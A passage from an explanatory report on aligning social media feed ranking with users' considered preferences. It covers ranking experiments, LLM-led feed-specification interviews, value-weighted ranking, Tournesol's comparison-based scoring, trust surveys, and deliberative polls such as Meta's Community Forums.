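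The index lets readers compare companies, which a company's own survey can't do, but it doesn't show why a figure changed. Motyl suggests that pressure from advertisers and regulators may have led to some improvements, but notes that the data can't isolate a cause. Changes in who uses a service can also affect the results. X lost more than a quarter of its monthly adult users in the United States over the period, and if the least happy users left, the figure could have stayed steady while the experience got worse for those who remained.

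### What ranking changes can move

Changes to ranking often affect what users report about specific experiences. If a platform gives more weight to a model that detects nudity, people see less nudity and fewer say they have seen it. Bullying is harder to detect, but some participants in the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues had reduced reports of it too. In a 2020 experiment at Instagram, recent product changes left bullying about as common, but the users who reported it described it as less severe.

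Satisfaction with the platform responds less. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favor what it called meaningful social interactions, such as comments between friends, and kept some users on the old ranking for comparison. The change raised the number of people who chose the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent, which would be an increase from 20 percent of people to 20.1 percent, for example. In a survey of 100,000 people, Facebook also found no difference in general well-being between people with the new ranking and a group kept on the old ranking for six months.

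This was one of the largest changes Facebook had made to its feed. Other major changes produced similar results. One internal document describes measures of users' sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. On a ten-point happiness scale with a standard deviation of 2, that would be less than a tenth of a point.

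To detect a difference of 0.05 reliably, a platform needs about 6,300 answers in each of two groups. At a response rate of 2 percent, it would have to show the survey to over 600,000 people. Facebook's survey of 100,000 was large enough to detect a difference of about 0.02 if the two groups were equal in size, but holdout groups are usually much smaller than their comparison groups.

Instagram asked both specific and broad questions when it tested hiding like counts. Hiding the counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent but had no measurable effect on well-being. One platform at the workshop summed up its experience as "a narrow scope works". It had managed to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it very hard to make people happier in general. Happiness also depends on health, work and family, and the order of posts in one app has only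 a small influence on it.

Broad measures sometimes change. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge (2026)* assigned 9,386 social media users to their platform's usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, four of which were designed to reduce polarization. Three outcomes showed statistically significant changes: polarization, positive experiences on the platform and active time. These effects are probably real, but they are not necessarily large.

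### Why small measured effects leave the total open

These experiments compare one ranking with another while both groups keep using the platform, so their results don't show that feeds barely affect people. If every version of a feed kept people up equally late, comparing two of them would show no effect on sleep.

Experiments on individual users also don't capture how publishers adapt to ranking changes, and many publishers say they are sensitive to them. Suppose a ranking that rewards outrage leads newspapers to write angrier headlines. A user in the holdout group still reads those headlines and talks to friends who have read them. The experiment measures the effect of changing one person's ranking while publishers keep responding to the ranking that most people have.

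Averages can hide large effects on a few people. If 5 percent of users became two points less happy and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only a tenth of a point, or 0.05 standard deviations in the example above. Dieting videos may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Several platforms at the workshop often saw effects differ widely by country, age or frequency of use, though others found that most changes affected groups about equally.

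Effects may also build up over years, while most tests last weeks or months. These possibilities mean the total effect could be large, but they aren't evidence that it is. People adapt to many things, so an effect that looks small after six months may fade instead of growing.

### Whether mood could be a ranking input

A platform could in principle send its users mood questions, train a model on the answers and rank posts by the mood they are likely to produce. The first obstacle is that a mood report isn't about any particular post. Suppose someone sees 100 posts in half an hour and their well-being falls by 0.10 standard deviations, as in the Twitter study, and suppose the feed caused all of the drop. The average post then accounts for 0.001 standard deviations. To detect an effect that small in an experiment, a platform would need about 16 million answers in each of two groups.

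The platform could more easily estimate the effect of a broad kind of post, for example by randomly showing some people fewer political posts and comparing their moods with those of other users. But the result would be an average across people who respond very differently. To learn how one user responds, the platform would need many answers from that user, and most people ignore even a single question.

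The second problem is that a post can be unpleasant and still worth seeing, and more data wouldn't solve it. A man watches a video about skin cancer, recognizes a mole on his own back and makes a doctor's appointment. If he gets a survey on his phone an hour later asking how he feels, he will say that he is anxious, and a system trained on mood would learn to show him fewer videos like that. It would probably show Dana the puppy every day. In the Twitter study, people who had gone looking for information reported more outrage, so a feed designed to minimize outrage might leave out the news they were looking for.

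The same study also found that people felt more belonging but less well-being when they used Twitter. The answers don't show how much of one is worth how much of the other, so someone would have to decide. A user might reasonably accept a worse mood to follow a war in the country where their parents live.

Mood questions don't meet the three conditions of a reflective preference well, because they don't cover what people want. The screenshot study of regret at least had people judge a session while looking at a record of it. User-level surveys about specific experiences are closer to something a platform could act on, and they are a useful independent check on changes made for other reasons. Seeing their own mood data could still help people form a considered preference. Someone who learns that they felt worse after 30 of their last 40 late-night sessions might ask for a different feed after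 11 p.m., or decide that keeping up with the news is worth feeling worse.

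## Asking people to describe the feed they want

Someone who wants a different feed after 11 p.m. can't get one by rating individual posts. It would be easier to ask for it once and have a model apply the request to every post. This removes the coverage problem of survey answers, because a request for calm posts about science applies even to a video uploaded a minute ago.

People who describe the feed they want have to put a vague wish into words, and a model then has to turn those words into a score for each post. Popowski, Wu and colleagues argue in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) that people often fail at the first step. Someone who asks for "funny posts" probably hasn't considered how much sarcasm they want, or whether jokes about politics count. Psychologists have found that people tend to think they understand something well until they have to explain it step by step. Librarians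 deal with a similar problem by asking visitors questions about what they need, because the first request is often incomplete or misleading.

### How the interview works

Popowski and colleagues built an interviewer from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model. It asks one question at a time, in three stages:

1. Purpose: what the person wants from the feed and how they want to feel while using it.
2. Topics: what belongs in the feed and what doesn't. Someone who wants science may mean astronomy but not human biology.
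3. Qualities: tone, framing and anything else that makes a post on the right topic welcome or unwelcome.

After each answer, the person marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The target is two or three questions per stage, and the model checks whether it has enough information before moving on. It then writes a specification, which the person can correct.

Before the interview, one participant had used two sentences to ask for unbiased, well-sourced news. The specification after the interview was many times longer and gave a score range to each kind of post. A short update on a court case with some background and a link to a reputable source would score between 0.8 and 1, a bare headline 0.1 or 0.2, and a rumor presented as fact 0.

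The system used these specifications to build feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create feeds from its public posts. GPT-5 first removed posts on irrelevant topics, then scored the rest from 0 to 1. When the researchers combined the two steps, posts on topics the person had ruled out could still score well by meeting the other criteria. The system searched 10,000 posts, and another 10,000 if it found fewer than 100 relevant ones. This took up to five minutes per feed, which is too slow for live use. Smaller models trained to imitate the scores might be fast enough.

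### Interviews compared with written descriptions

The main experiment had 400 American participants, all regular users of X. Everyone first wrote a description of a feed they would like, with minimal instructions, and this description produced their baseline feed. About half then took the interview. The others wrote a second description after reading advice to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid. This comparison matters because people might do better on a second attempt with good advice, even without an interview.

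Participants then saw their two feeds side by side without labels, rated the top 20 posts in each and said which feed they preferred.

| Which feed people preferred | After the interview | After a second written description |
|---|---|---|
| New feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Baseline feed | 29% | 28% |

The interview feeds had a statistically significant lead over the baseline, but the feeds from second descriptions didn't. People liked 56 percent of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50 percent in their baseline feeds, and disliked 22 percent, compared with 28 percent.

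Some of the improvements came from simple questions. One sports fan's baseline feed was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues mattered, the fan named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Another participant wanted news about "my community" but hadn't said that this was northeast Ohio. Written advice seldom produced such details, and several people who wrote a second description could hardly tell their two feeds apart. The interview took longer, but people found it no more mentally demanding and slightly less frustrating.

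The interview's advantage is harder to interpret because people who had taken it rated both of their feeds lower than the other group did. According to the study's statistical model, they rated their interview feeds only about as highly as the other group rated its baseline feeds. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting, which one would expect if it led them to reflect. But it may also have lowered their opinion of the baseline feed without producing a much better one. Participants may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favored it because they had worked harder on it. The comments about soccer and Ohio name specific differences between the feeds, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

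### Why people can approve a description and not prefer the feed

An earlier version of the experiment, with 102 participants, had a more puzzling result. People approved specifications containing many preferences they hadn't mentioned before. They liked 67 percent of the posts in the interview feeds and 60 percent of those in the baseline feeds. When they chose between pairs of posts, their choices matched the interview feed's order 61 percent of the time and the baseline's 48 percent. Yet they were almost evenly split overall, with 40 percent preferring the interview feed and 38 percent the baseline.

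Popowski and colleagues think the system lost information about which preferences mattered most. People set priorities in a short description by leaving things out. One participant asked for positive posts that would help them enjoy life and learn. The interview turned this into a detailed specification about fashion, and the participant preferred the baseline feed because it was more positive.

Suppose a model gives a post one point for being positive and one point for each of four mild fashion preferences it meets. A gloomy post that meets all four preferences ranks above a cheerful post that meets none, by 4 points to 1. If being positive were worth ten points, the cheerful post would rank higher, by 10 to 4.

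A shortage of suitable posts could also explain the result. The researchers examined eight cases in which people complained that their interview feed contained irrelevant posts. In four, the system had scored the posts in that feed markedly lower than those in the baseline feed, so it had evidently run out of good matches. In two more, the scores were slightly lower. Better information about people's priorities would help here too, because the system could relax the less important requirements first, but it wouldn't increase the number of suitable posts.

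The model may also have scored posts badly, for example by mistaking a sarcastic post for a hopeful one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same model scored both feeds, and its ranking matched people's choices better when it worked from the interview. But 61 percent isn't much better than guessing, and a longer specification gives a model more to get wrong. To tell bad scoring from lost priorities, researchers could ask people whether each post met each of their criteria. If the model's answers matched theirs, the problem would be how it combined the criteria.

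Repetition may best explain why the feed as a whole didn't improve when its posts did. Someone can like each of 20 posts about the same baseball team and still find the feed dull. In the main experiment, some people who preferred the baseline feed called the interview feed too narrow, and one described it as "extremely repetitive". The system couldn't correct this because it scored each post separately. Losing people's priorities should also have lowered the ratings of individual posts, but those ratings rose on average. The average may hide failures, though, since people had stronger opinions about interview feeds, both positive and negative.

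Chance may also explain part of the puzzle. About 50 people took the interview in the earlier experiment, too few to reliably distinguish a 40–38 split from the 48–29 split in the larger experiment.

The researchers added the importance ratings after the first experiment, and the interview feeds came out ahead in the second. This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because between the experiments they also told the interviewer to avoid excessive detail and to suggest only kinds of posts that were likely to exist. They still consider priorities a major weakness. A direct test would be to build two feeds from the same interview, one with the importance ratings and one without, and ask people which they prefer.

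### Ranking by values

Free text lets people ask for almost anything, which is partly why it is hard to translate into a ranking. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead use a fixed list of the 19 basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbors, such as caring and concern for equality, have similar motives, and values on opposite sides, such as tradition and independent thought, tend to conflict.

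GPT-4o reads a post's text, images and links and scores it from 0 to 6 on each value. A 6 means the post strongly expresses the value, and a 0 means it either doesn't express the value or contradicts it, so a cruel post and a weather forecast both get a 0 for caring. The researchers tested the model on 4,562 posts that at least four people had labeled. Its scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points on average, while one person's scores differed from the average of the others' by 1.07. The model was about as reliable as an individual person, but people often disagree about what a post expresses.

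Each value also gets a weight w between −1, for much less of it, and 1, for much more. If v is the post's score on a value:

Score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Suppose Dana wants more caring and nature and less novelty in her feed, and leaves the other 16 weights at zero. The street fight video gets 2 points for caring because a bystander steps in to help.

| Value | Dana's weight | Street fight | Documentary |
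|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Caring | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Connection to nature | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total score | | −1 | 0.5 |

The fight scores −0.5 × 6 + 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = −1, and the documentary scores −0.5 × 4 + 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, so the documentary comes first. If Dana changes the novelty weight to 0.5, the fight comes first, 5 to 4.5. At 0.25 they tie at 3.5, and the fight comes first because ties keep the platform's original order. If Dana ranks by caring alone, the fight also comes first, which is probably not what she wanted.

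### Whether people recognize their own values in a feed

In their first experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues based the weights on a 57-item questionnaire about personal values. For each of the 141 participants, they identified the four most important values that appeared in posts from that person's recommended feed on X. They tested one value at a time, giving it a weight of 1 and the rest 0. Each participant saw 20 posts ranked by that value beside 20 in X's own order, and had to say which set reflected the value more. Participants were right 76.1 percent of the time, and 37 percent of them were right in all four rounds.

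Some values were much easier to recognize than others. People picked the right feed about 90 percent of the time for caring but only 62 percent for independent actions. For avoiding upsetting others, the figure was 47 percent, about what guessing would give.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and watched the feed change. Each person could move a randomly assigned number of sliders, either one to five or all 19. Participants then compared feeds of new posts and tried to tell those ranked with their own settings from X's. They succeeded 63.4 percent of the time overall, 72.6 percent if they had changed one slider and 61.5 percent if they had changed more. Assuming that participants guessed when they couldn't tell the feeds apart, those who had changed more than one slider recognized their settings in only about 23 percent of the comparisons.

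Both experiments measured whether people could recognize a feed, which doesn't show whether they preferred it. Someone may easily spot the feed about caring and still find it preachy. The formula makes this more likely because it gives more points to strongly expressed values. In the feeds people had configured, the expression of all values rose, including values they had not especially favored. A useful post about a bus schedule change expresses few values, so it would score close to zero under almost any settings.

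The experiments also show why a platform shouldn't simply take its weights from a values questionnaire. Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the correlation between questionnaire answers and slider settings averaged 0.39. The two were clearly but loosely related, even though people filled in the questionnaire just before setting the sliders. Someone can, for example, value tradition in family life without wanting to read about it on X.

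The order of people's value-based feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average of 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. But the comparison covers only how X ordered posts it had already selected for each user. Errors in the value scores would also push the average toward zero.

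### Requests on large platforms

Since late 2025, large platforms have introduced simpler ways to describe a feed. Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which arrived in Reels in December 2025 and in the main feed in June 2026, shows people the topics the system thinks they are interested in and lets them add or remove some. In a post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Instagram's Adam Mosseri explained that ranking systems store posts as coordinates that no human can read, but language models can now describe clusters of similar posts in ordinary words.

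At launch, the tool handled only topics, so people could not use it to ask for calmer posts, though Mosseri said the company was working on moods, people and types of content. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, pointed out that it also offered no way to ask for more posts from accounts a person already follows. That is an awkward gap, because following an account is one of the clearest requests a user can make.

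On Threads, users can change their feed for three days by writing "Dear Algo" and a request in a public post. They can also repost someone else's request to try it on their own feed (Meta, 2026). Few people would want to say publicly that they need a break from posts about dieting or pregnancy. In June 2026 Threads added private requests, which last one, three or seven days, according to *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian overview of these tools.

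Hutchinson reports that Facebook's version, from October 2026, may ask a follow-up question when someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested". This is like a short version of the interview, and the answer could show whether the person who wants fewer posts like the one about a cousin's convertible is tired of the cousin or of cars.

MySky, a feed for Bluesky, gives users the most detailed controls of these products. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, report that it has more than 60,000 daily users. They can set how much of the feed comes from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, familiar authors and topics, and popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others, so people have to set priorities, which was hard to get them to do in the interview. Other sliders control how much the ranking favors engaging posts, constructive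 posts and politics. Many of the daily users may never touch a slider, though, since few people use most controls on other platforms.

### How considered the descriptions are

The interview meets two of the three conditions for a reflective preference fairly well. People answer without a feed in front of them, and the first questions are about their purpose. The interview does less well on the third condition, having the relevant information, because people describe a feed before seeing any of its posts and don't know which combinations of topic and tone are rare. They could correct the specification before the system built the feed, but not afterward, when they would have known more.

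The interview may also not always record the participant's own preferences. Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. A suggestion can help someone express a wish they already had, or it can give them a new one. Giving participants a chance to reject the same suggestion a week later would provide better evidence of whether the wish was their own.

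Because the values questionnaire asks about life in general, people answering it are even further removed from what appeals to them in the moment, but they also can't tell how their answers will change a feed. Sliders with a live preview show this effect, though people may then adjust them until the top few posts look appealing, so their choices again depend partly on what appeals in the moment.

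Requests on Threads are the most tied to the moment. Meta presents Dear Algo, the feature for making them, as a way to tell the app what is important "in the moment". But people have to stop scrolling and write a sentence to use it, which takes more thought than tapping a star.

Both research teams tested their feeds in a single session, so none of these findings show whether people would keep using the feeds they asked for. A feed of careful science posts may appeal more on the first evening than on the tenth.

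On Threads, a request made through Dear Algo expires after three days. Users have to interact with the new posts to keep seeing them, according to Briefly's *Threads' new 'Dear Algo' feature lets you tell the algorithm*, so whether a request has a lasting effect depends on engagement. Someone who asks for documentaries and then skips them would lose them after three days, even if they were trying to break the habit of skipping them.

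## Collective ratings and deliberation about what feeds should promote

Someone who asks for documentaries is asking about their own feed, but posts also affect people who never see them. Suppose a video mocks a boy for his stammer. A thousand of his schoolmates watch it, and most sincerely say it was worth their time. The boy has deleted the app, so no survey will reach him, and a ranking system that learns from viewers' answers will show the video to more people. Similarly, a false rumor that a polling station has closed can keep someone from voting even if they only heard it from a neighbor.

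Individual answers also don't settle some disagreements. One user might think everyone should see footage from a war, while another thinks nobody should come across it unprepared. A platform can give each of them the feed they want, but it still has to decide what to show a new user who hasn't expressed a preference. Surveys about whether a post is good for the world get people to think about others, but the platform still needs a way to resolve conflicting answers. Some projects therefore combine many people's ratings into one score for a publisher or video. Others bring a smaller group together to discuss what a platform should do.

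### Facebook's survey of trust in publishers

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favor news sources its users trusted. BuzzFeed News obtained the survey behind the change, and Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, reprinted it. In the survey's only two questions, Facebook asked people whether they recognized certain websites and how much they trusted each one, from "Entirely" to "Not at all". Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the answers would change the balance of news in the feed but not the amount.

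Facebook could apply a publisher's rating to every article it published, but the survey couldn't help with publishers that few people knew, so a careful small-town newspaper would have gained nothing from it. Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's feed, called trust "an important signal with limited coverage" because it counted heavily, but only for publishers with enough answers.

The survey's main weakness was the likely basis for people's answers, rather than the short length that journalists mocked. Steven Smith, a political scientist, told the journalism institute Poynter (2018) that asking a great many people about randomly chosen sites was "not a bad strategy". He was more worried that people would know the sources they already used, skip the ones they didn't know, and distrust the ones that clashed with their beliefs. The survey included no information about a publisher's record of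 errors and corrections, so even people who answered slowly and honestly could be relying mostly on habit.

*Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) proposes having a representative sample of citizens score individual news stories for their civic value and using the scores to reorder recommendations. Participants would judge a story they had just read rather than a news brand. The sample would include people who would never volunteer to rate the news, though participants might still give the answers they thought a good citizen would give.

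### Approval across opposed groups

Averaging people's ratings can hide deep disagreement. Smith expected conservatives to rate Fox News very high and liberals to rate it very low, so its average might be close to that of a publisher that nearly everyone rates in the middle. Mosseri said that Facebook was instead looking for sources "trusted by people with a wide range of reading habits".

One simple way to measure this is to score each publisher by its rating in the group that trusts it least. Suppose a platform surveys 700 people who mostly read right-wing sites and 300 who mostly read left-wing ones:

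| Publisher | Trusted by the 700 | Trusted by the 300 | Trusted overall | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing partisan site | 90% | 10% | 66% | 10% |
| Miracle-cure site | 65% | 55% | 62% | 55% |
| Wire service | 60% | 50% | 57% | 50% |

The partisan site has the highest overall figure because its supporters outnumber its opponents, but it comes last when the platform uses the lower of the two sides' figures. The miracle-cure site then comes first, because many people on both sides mistakenly approve of it. Approval across groups shows that a source appeals to more than one camp, which isn't evidence that it is accurate.

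The result also depends on how the platform divides people. If it groups them by politics, it may miss that young people trust a publisher and older people don't. Polis, an online tool for public consultations, groups participants by their patterns of agreement instead of choosing the groups in advance, and then highlights statements that bridge the groups, according to *Rules Before Oracles* (2026). *Bridging Systems* (2023) applies the same idea to social media feeds and in-person mediation.

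### How Tournesol scores videos

Tournesol, a research project run by a Swiss association, asks volunteers which YouTube videos deserve a wide audience. Contributors see two videos side by side and move a slider toward the one that "should be largely recommended". They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as whether they are reliable, encourage better habits or help people relax. Tournesol then recommends the highest-scoring videos on its website and, through a browser extension, on YouTube's home page.

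In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) explain that they chose comparisons because people use rating scales differently. A strict mathematician might give a good lecture three stars while an easygoing music fan gives a mediocre clip five. Their strictness no longer matters if each of them compares two videos directly.

Tournesol's model gives each video a personal score θ for every contributor who has rated it, and a global score ρ that it uses for recommendations. It chooses the scores that make this total as small as possible:

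Total = the sum of ln(1 + e^(rt)) over all comparisons + the sum of w|θ − ρ| over all personal scores + the sum of ρ² over all videos

In the first part, r is the slider's position, from −1 if the left video is far better to 1 if the right one is, and t is the left video's personal score minus the right one's. This part gets smaller as the scores better match the contributor's choices. It is based on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. In that model, a video that leads by one point is e (about 2.7) times as likely to win a comparison as to lose it.

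The second part pulls each contributor's personal score for a video and the global score toward each other. The weight w is R/(R + 3), where R is the number of times the contributor has compared that video with others. It is a quarter after one comparison and half after three, and it never reaches 1. The third part keeps a video's global score near zero until enough people have rated it. The full formula has two adjustable settings, and Tournesol set both to 1 in 2021.

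Suppose Mei is the first contributor to rate Dana's three videos. She moves the slider all the way toward the documentary when she compares it with the puppy, and all the way toward the puppy when she compares it with the street fight. When the documentary's personal score is t points above the puppy's, raising it further shrinks the first part of the total at a rate of 1/(1 + e^t) and increases the second part at a rate of ¼. The two rates are equal when e^t is 3, which puts the documentary 1.10 points above the puppy. The same calculation puts the fight 1.10 points below the puppy. Mei never compared the documentary with the fight, but the model puts them 2.20 points apart, which corresponds to odds of nine to one that she would choose the documentary.

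Mei has much less effect on the global scores. She pulls the documentary's score up with a force of ¼, and the third part of the formula pulls it back with a force of 2ρ, so the two balance at ρ = 0.125. Five contributors who made the same choices would pull five times as hard.

| Video | Mei's personal score | Global score with Mei alone | Global score with five who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 1.10 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
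| Puppy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Street fight | −1.10 | −0.125 | −0.625 |

If a sixth contributor made the opposite choices, the documentary's global score would fall from 0.625 to 0.5. It would fall no further if that person's score for the documentary were −100, because each person's pull on the global score depends only on w. Hoang and colleagues call this principle "one voter, one unit force". With a plain average, a score of −100 would have lowered the documentary's global score far more.

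Contributors do not have equal influence. Someone who has compared the documentary with many other videos has almost four times as much influence on its score as someone who has compared it once. The limit also applies to each video separately, so a person who rates 1,000 videos affects 1,000 scores.

When many people have rated a video, its global score approaches the median of their personal scores. This limits the influence of a few extreme contributors, but not that of a majority. If 60 percent of contributors love a partisan documentary and 40 percent detest it, the median contributor loves it, and Tournesol would recommend it. A system that ranked videos by approval across groups would rank it low.

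Some answers also had no effect on the scores in the 2021 model. If a contributor leaves the slider in the middle to rate two items as equally good, r is zero and the first part of the formula is the same whatever the scores are. Tournesol later adopted a more general form of the Bradley-Terry model. It also added a step that puts everyone's scores on a common scale, since some contributors push the slider to the ends and others keep it near the middle.

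### Who takes part in Tournesol

By August 2023, more than 7,000 contributors had made over 137,000 comparisons covering more than 27,000 videos, according to an updated version of a second paper called *Tournesol*, by Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022). That is about 20 comparisons per contributor and ten per video, but these averages are misleading because, in the 2021 data, a few people had made most of the comparisons while the majority had made very few. The project's founders expected young, tech-savvy men to be overrepresented. Contributors also seemed to rate mostly videos they admired, so the data probably contain little information about the videos a feed most needs to demote.

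Anyone can open an account, so Tournesol also has to limit the influence of fake ones. It gives a trust score of 0.8 to people with email addresses from organizations such as the World Health Organization, which don't give addresses to strangers. Everyone else, including people with Gmail addresses, starts at zero and needs other contributors to vouch that they are real. A contributor with a trust score of 0.8 who vouches for one person gives that person about 0.11. If the same contributor vouches for 1,000 fake accounts, those accounts receive less than 0.64 in total. The total can grow if the fake accounts then vouch for one another, but Hoang and colleagues proved that one contributor's vouching cannot add more than four times that contributor's own trust.

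These rules make Tournesol hard to capture, but they give university staff and their friends an advantage over the general public. The project is also still tiny compared with YouTube. Its Firefox extension had 1,707 users in May 2026.

Tournesol asks contributors to think about everyone's feed, but they can rate a lecture without checking any of its facts. The founders conceded that many people would not think through the side effects of promoting a video widely. Tournesol therefore records how long contributors take and how they move the slider, hoping to learn to recognize the judgments they would stand by.

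### How a deliberative poll works

Deliberation gives people information and arguments before they answer. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

Organizers of a deliberation invite a random sample of the population, then choose members by lottery from the people who accept. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes this two-step selection, which organizers usually adjust so that the members resemble the population. Members fill in a questionnaire, study briefing materials with arguments on each side, talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. They then fill in the questionnaire again.

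A citizens' assembly works in a similar way but takes longer and produces written recommendations. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes a typical assembly as about 100 people who meet for five to thirty days, spread over weeks or months. Members can ask to hear from particular experts and groups, so the organizers don't fully control what the members learn.

Suppose an assembly considers whether a platform should rank videos lower if they humiliate an identifiable child. A member might support the rule at first, then hear from a filmmaker whose documentary about school bullying would disappear from people's feeds. She might end up supporting the rule with an exception for videos that the child's family has approved, which no number of slider ratings would have produced.

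Participants in deliberative polls typically learn something, and their average opinions often change substantially. They can also become less polarized on complex policy questions, though this is less likely on symbolic issues tied to people's identities. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, which suggests that participants do more than drift toward whatever their group thinks. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, says in its 2024 report on a forum about AI that opinions people keep after hearing the arguments against them are also considered opinions.

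### Proposals for platforms

Governments have already used randomly selected groups of citizens for questions about technology. In 2024, a German citizens' panel on disinformation worked with input from thousands of people online. Aviv Ovadya, a technology researcher, wants platforms to use such groups too. In the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy*, he argues that decisions about the speech of billions of people now rest mainly with chief executives, who face heavy pressure from partisan and authoritarian governments. He argues that a randomly selected public body could give a platform a mandate that neither executives nor governments can supply.

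Random selection matters to this argument because open consultations, according to an essay from the Harvard Ash Center (2024), draw the people a decision affects most, businesses that stand to profit, and people on the extremes, but leave out the vast majority. A representative group of 40 to 500 people would include some of that majority.

In a 2022 talk, also called *Towards Platform Democracy*, Ovadya said one of his reasons was to let people decide for themselves whether ranking systems should help bridge divides. That question suits an assembly, because members couldn't judge millions of videos but could decide whether approval across groups should count in the value function and compare sample feeds with different weights. Ovadya was also working with large platforms on pilots for "hot potato issues" such as political ads.

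### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has gone furthest in trying this. It has held five Community Forums since 2022, and Meta lists their topics and sizes:

| Date | Topic | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation | 5 | 257 |
| December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse | 32 | Over 6,300 |
| October 2023 | Principles for generative AI | 4 | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | Personalized and proactive AI agents | 5 | 887 |
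| November 2025 | Uses of AI agents (with other companies) | 2 | 503 |

The metaverse forum was by far the largest. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Meta said it was probably the largest deliberative exercise ever. Over one weekend, participants speaking 23 languages considered 56 proposals, mostly about what Meta should do about bullying in members-only virtual spaces. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without deliberating, so that the researchers could separate the effects of deliberation from those of other events at the time.

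The Stanford lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* gives the share of participants who supported each proposal before and after:

| Proposal for members-only spaces | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Give platform owners access to video recordings | 59% | 71% |
| Make spaces with repeated bullying less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Require their creators to take a moderation course | 67% | 78% |
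| Warn users who enter them | 76% | 85% |
| Remove them | 39% | 43% |
| Ban their creators from making more | 38% | 45% |

Participants became more willing to have the platform intervene, but most still opposed the harshest penalties. The shifts look smaller in the average ratings. Support for access to video rose by 12 percentage points, yet the average rating rose only from 6.8 to 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Many people must have changed their rating only slightly, but enough to go from not supporting the proposal to supporting it.

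By the end, the share of factual questions that participants answered correctly had also risen by about ten percentage points. More than 80 percent of participants thought the experts had presented different views in a balanced way, and 79 percent were confident that Meta would take the results seriously.

It is hard to tell how justified that confidence was. Meta says the forum played a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", a tool that automatically detects speech, to creators on Horizon, its virtual-reality platform. But mute assist works in public worlds, while the forum's central question was about members-only ones. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies, a site about digital participation, that "the commitment is very real", but the company has kept the right to decide what to do with each result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024)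 calls the forums initial steps.

No deliberative body is known to have decided how a major platform ranks its feed. None of Meta's five forums was about feed ranking. The closest they came was the proposal to make abusive virtual rooms less visible, which is a kind of ranking decision but does not apply to feeds. Meta says it looks for topics that are significant, involve difficult trade-offs and affect more than one product. The ranking of Facebook, Instagram and Threads seems to meet all three criteria.

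### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

An assembly can agree on a rule, but someone still has to apply it to every post. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) describes extending thoughtful dialogue beyond small settings as a long-standing problem for supporters of deliberation. One possible solution is to collect a small number of considered judgments and train a model to predict the rest, as platforms already do with survey answers.

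Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, investigated whether quick judgments could make up for a shortage of slow ones. In their example, a student looking for a lecture on YouTube may think one is excellent after 30 seconds, then find it full of errors after five hours of fact-checking. Collecting millions of five-hour reviews is impractical, but platforms have plenty of clicks and likes, which may help predict what a careful reviewer would conclude.

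The researchers collected about 26,500 judgments on two tasks. In one, people estimated the probability that a quantity was above or below some number, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They had 15 seconds to answer, then another minute to revise their answer, and then another three minutes. In the other, people judged whether statements by politicians and journalists were true. They had 30 seconds at first, then another 90 seconds, and then another six minutes, and they could search the web.

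The models had to predict people's final answers. The researchers hid most of the slow judgments during training to imitate a setting where they are scarce. The table shows the best model's error in each case, measured as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the person gave.

| Slow judgments available for training | Estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
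| All | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| 10% | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| 3% | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| None (always predict 50%) | 0.138 | 0.137 |

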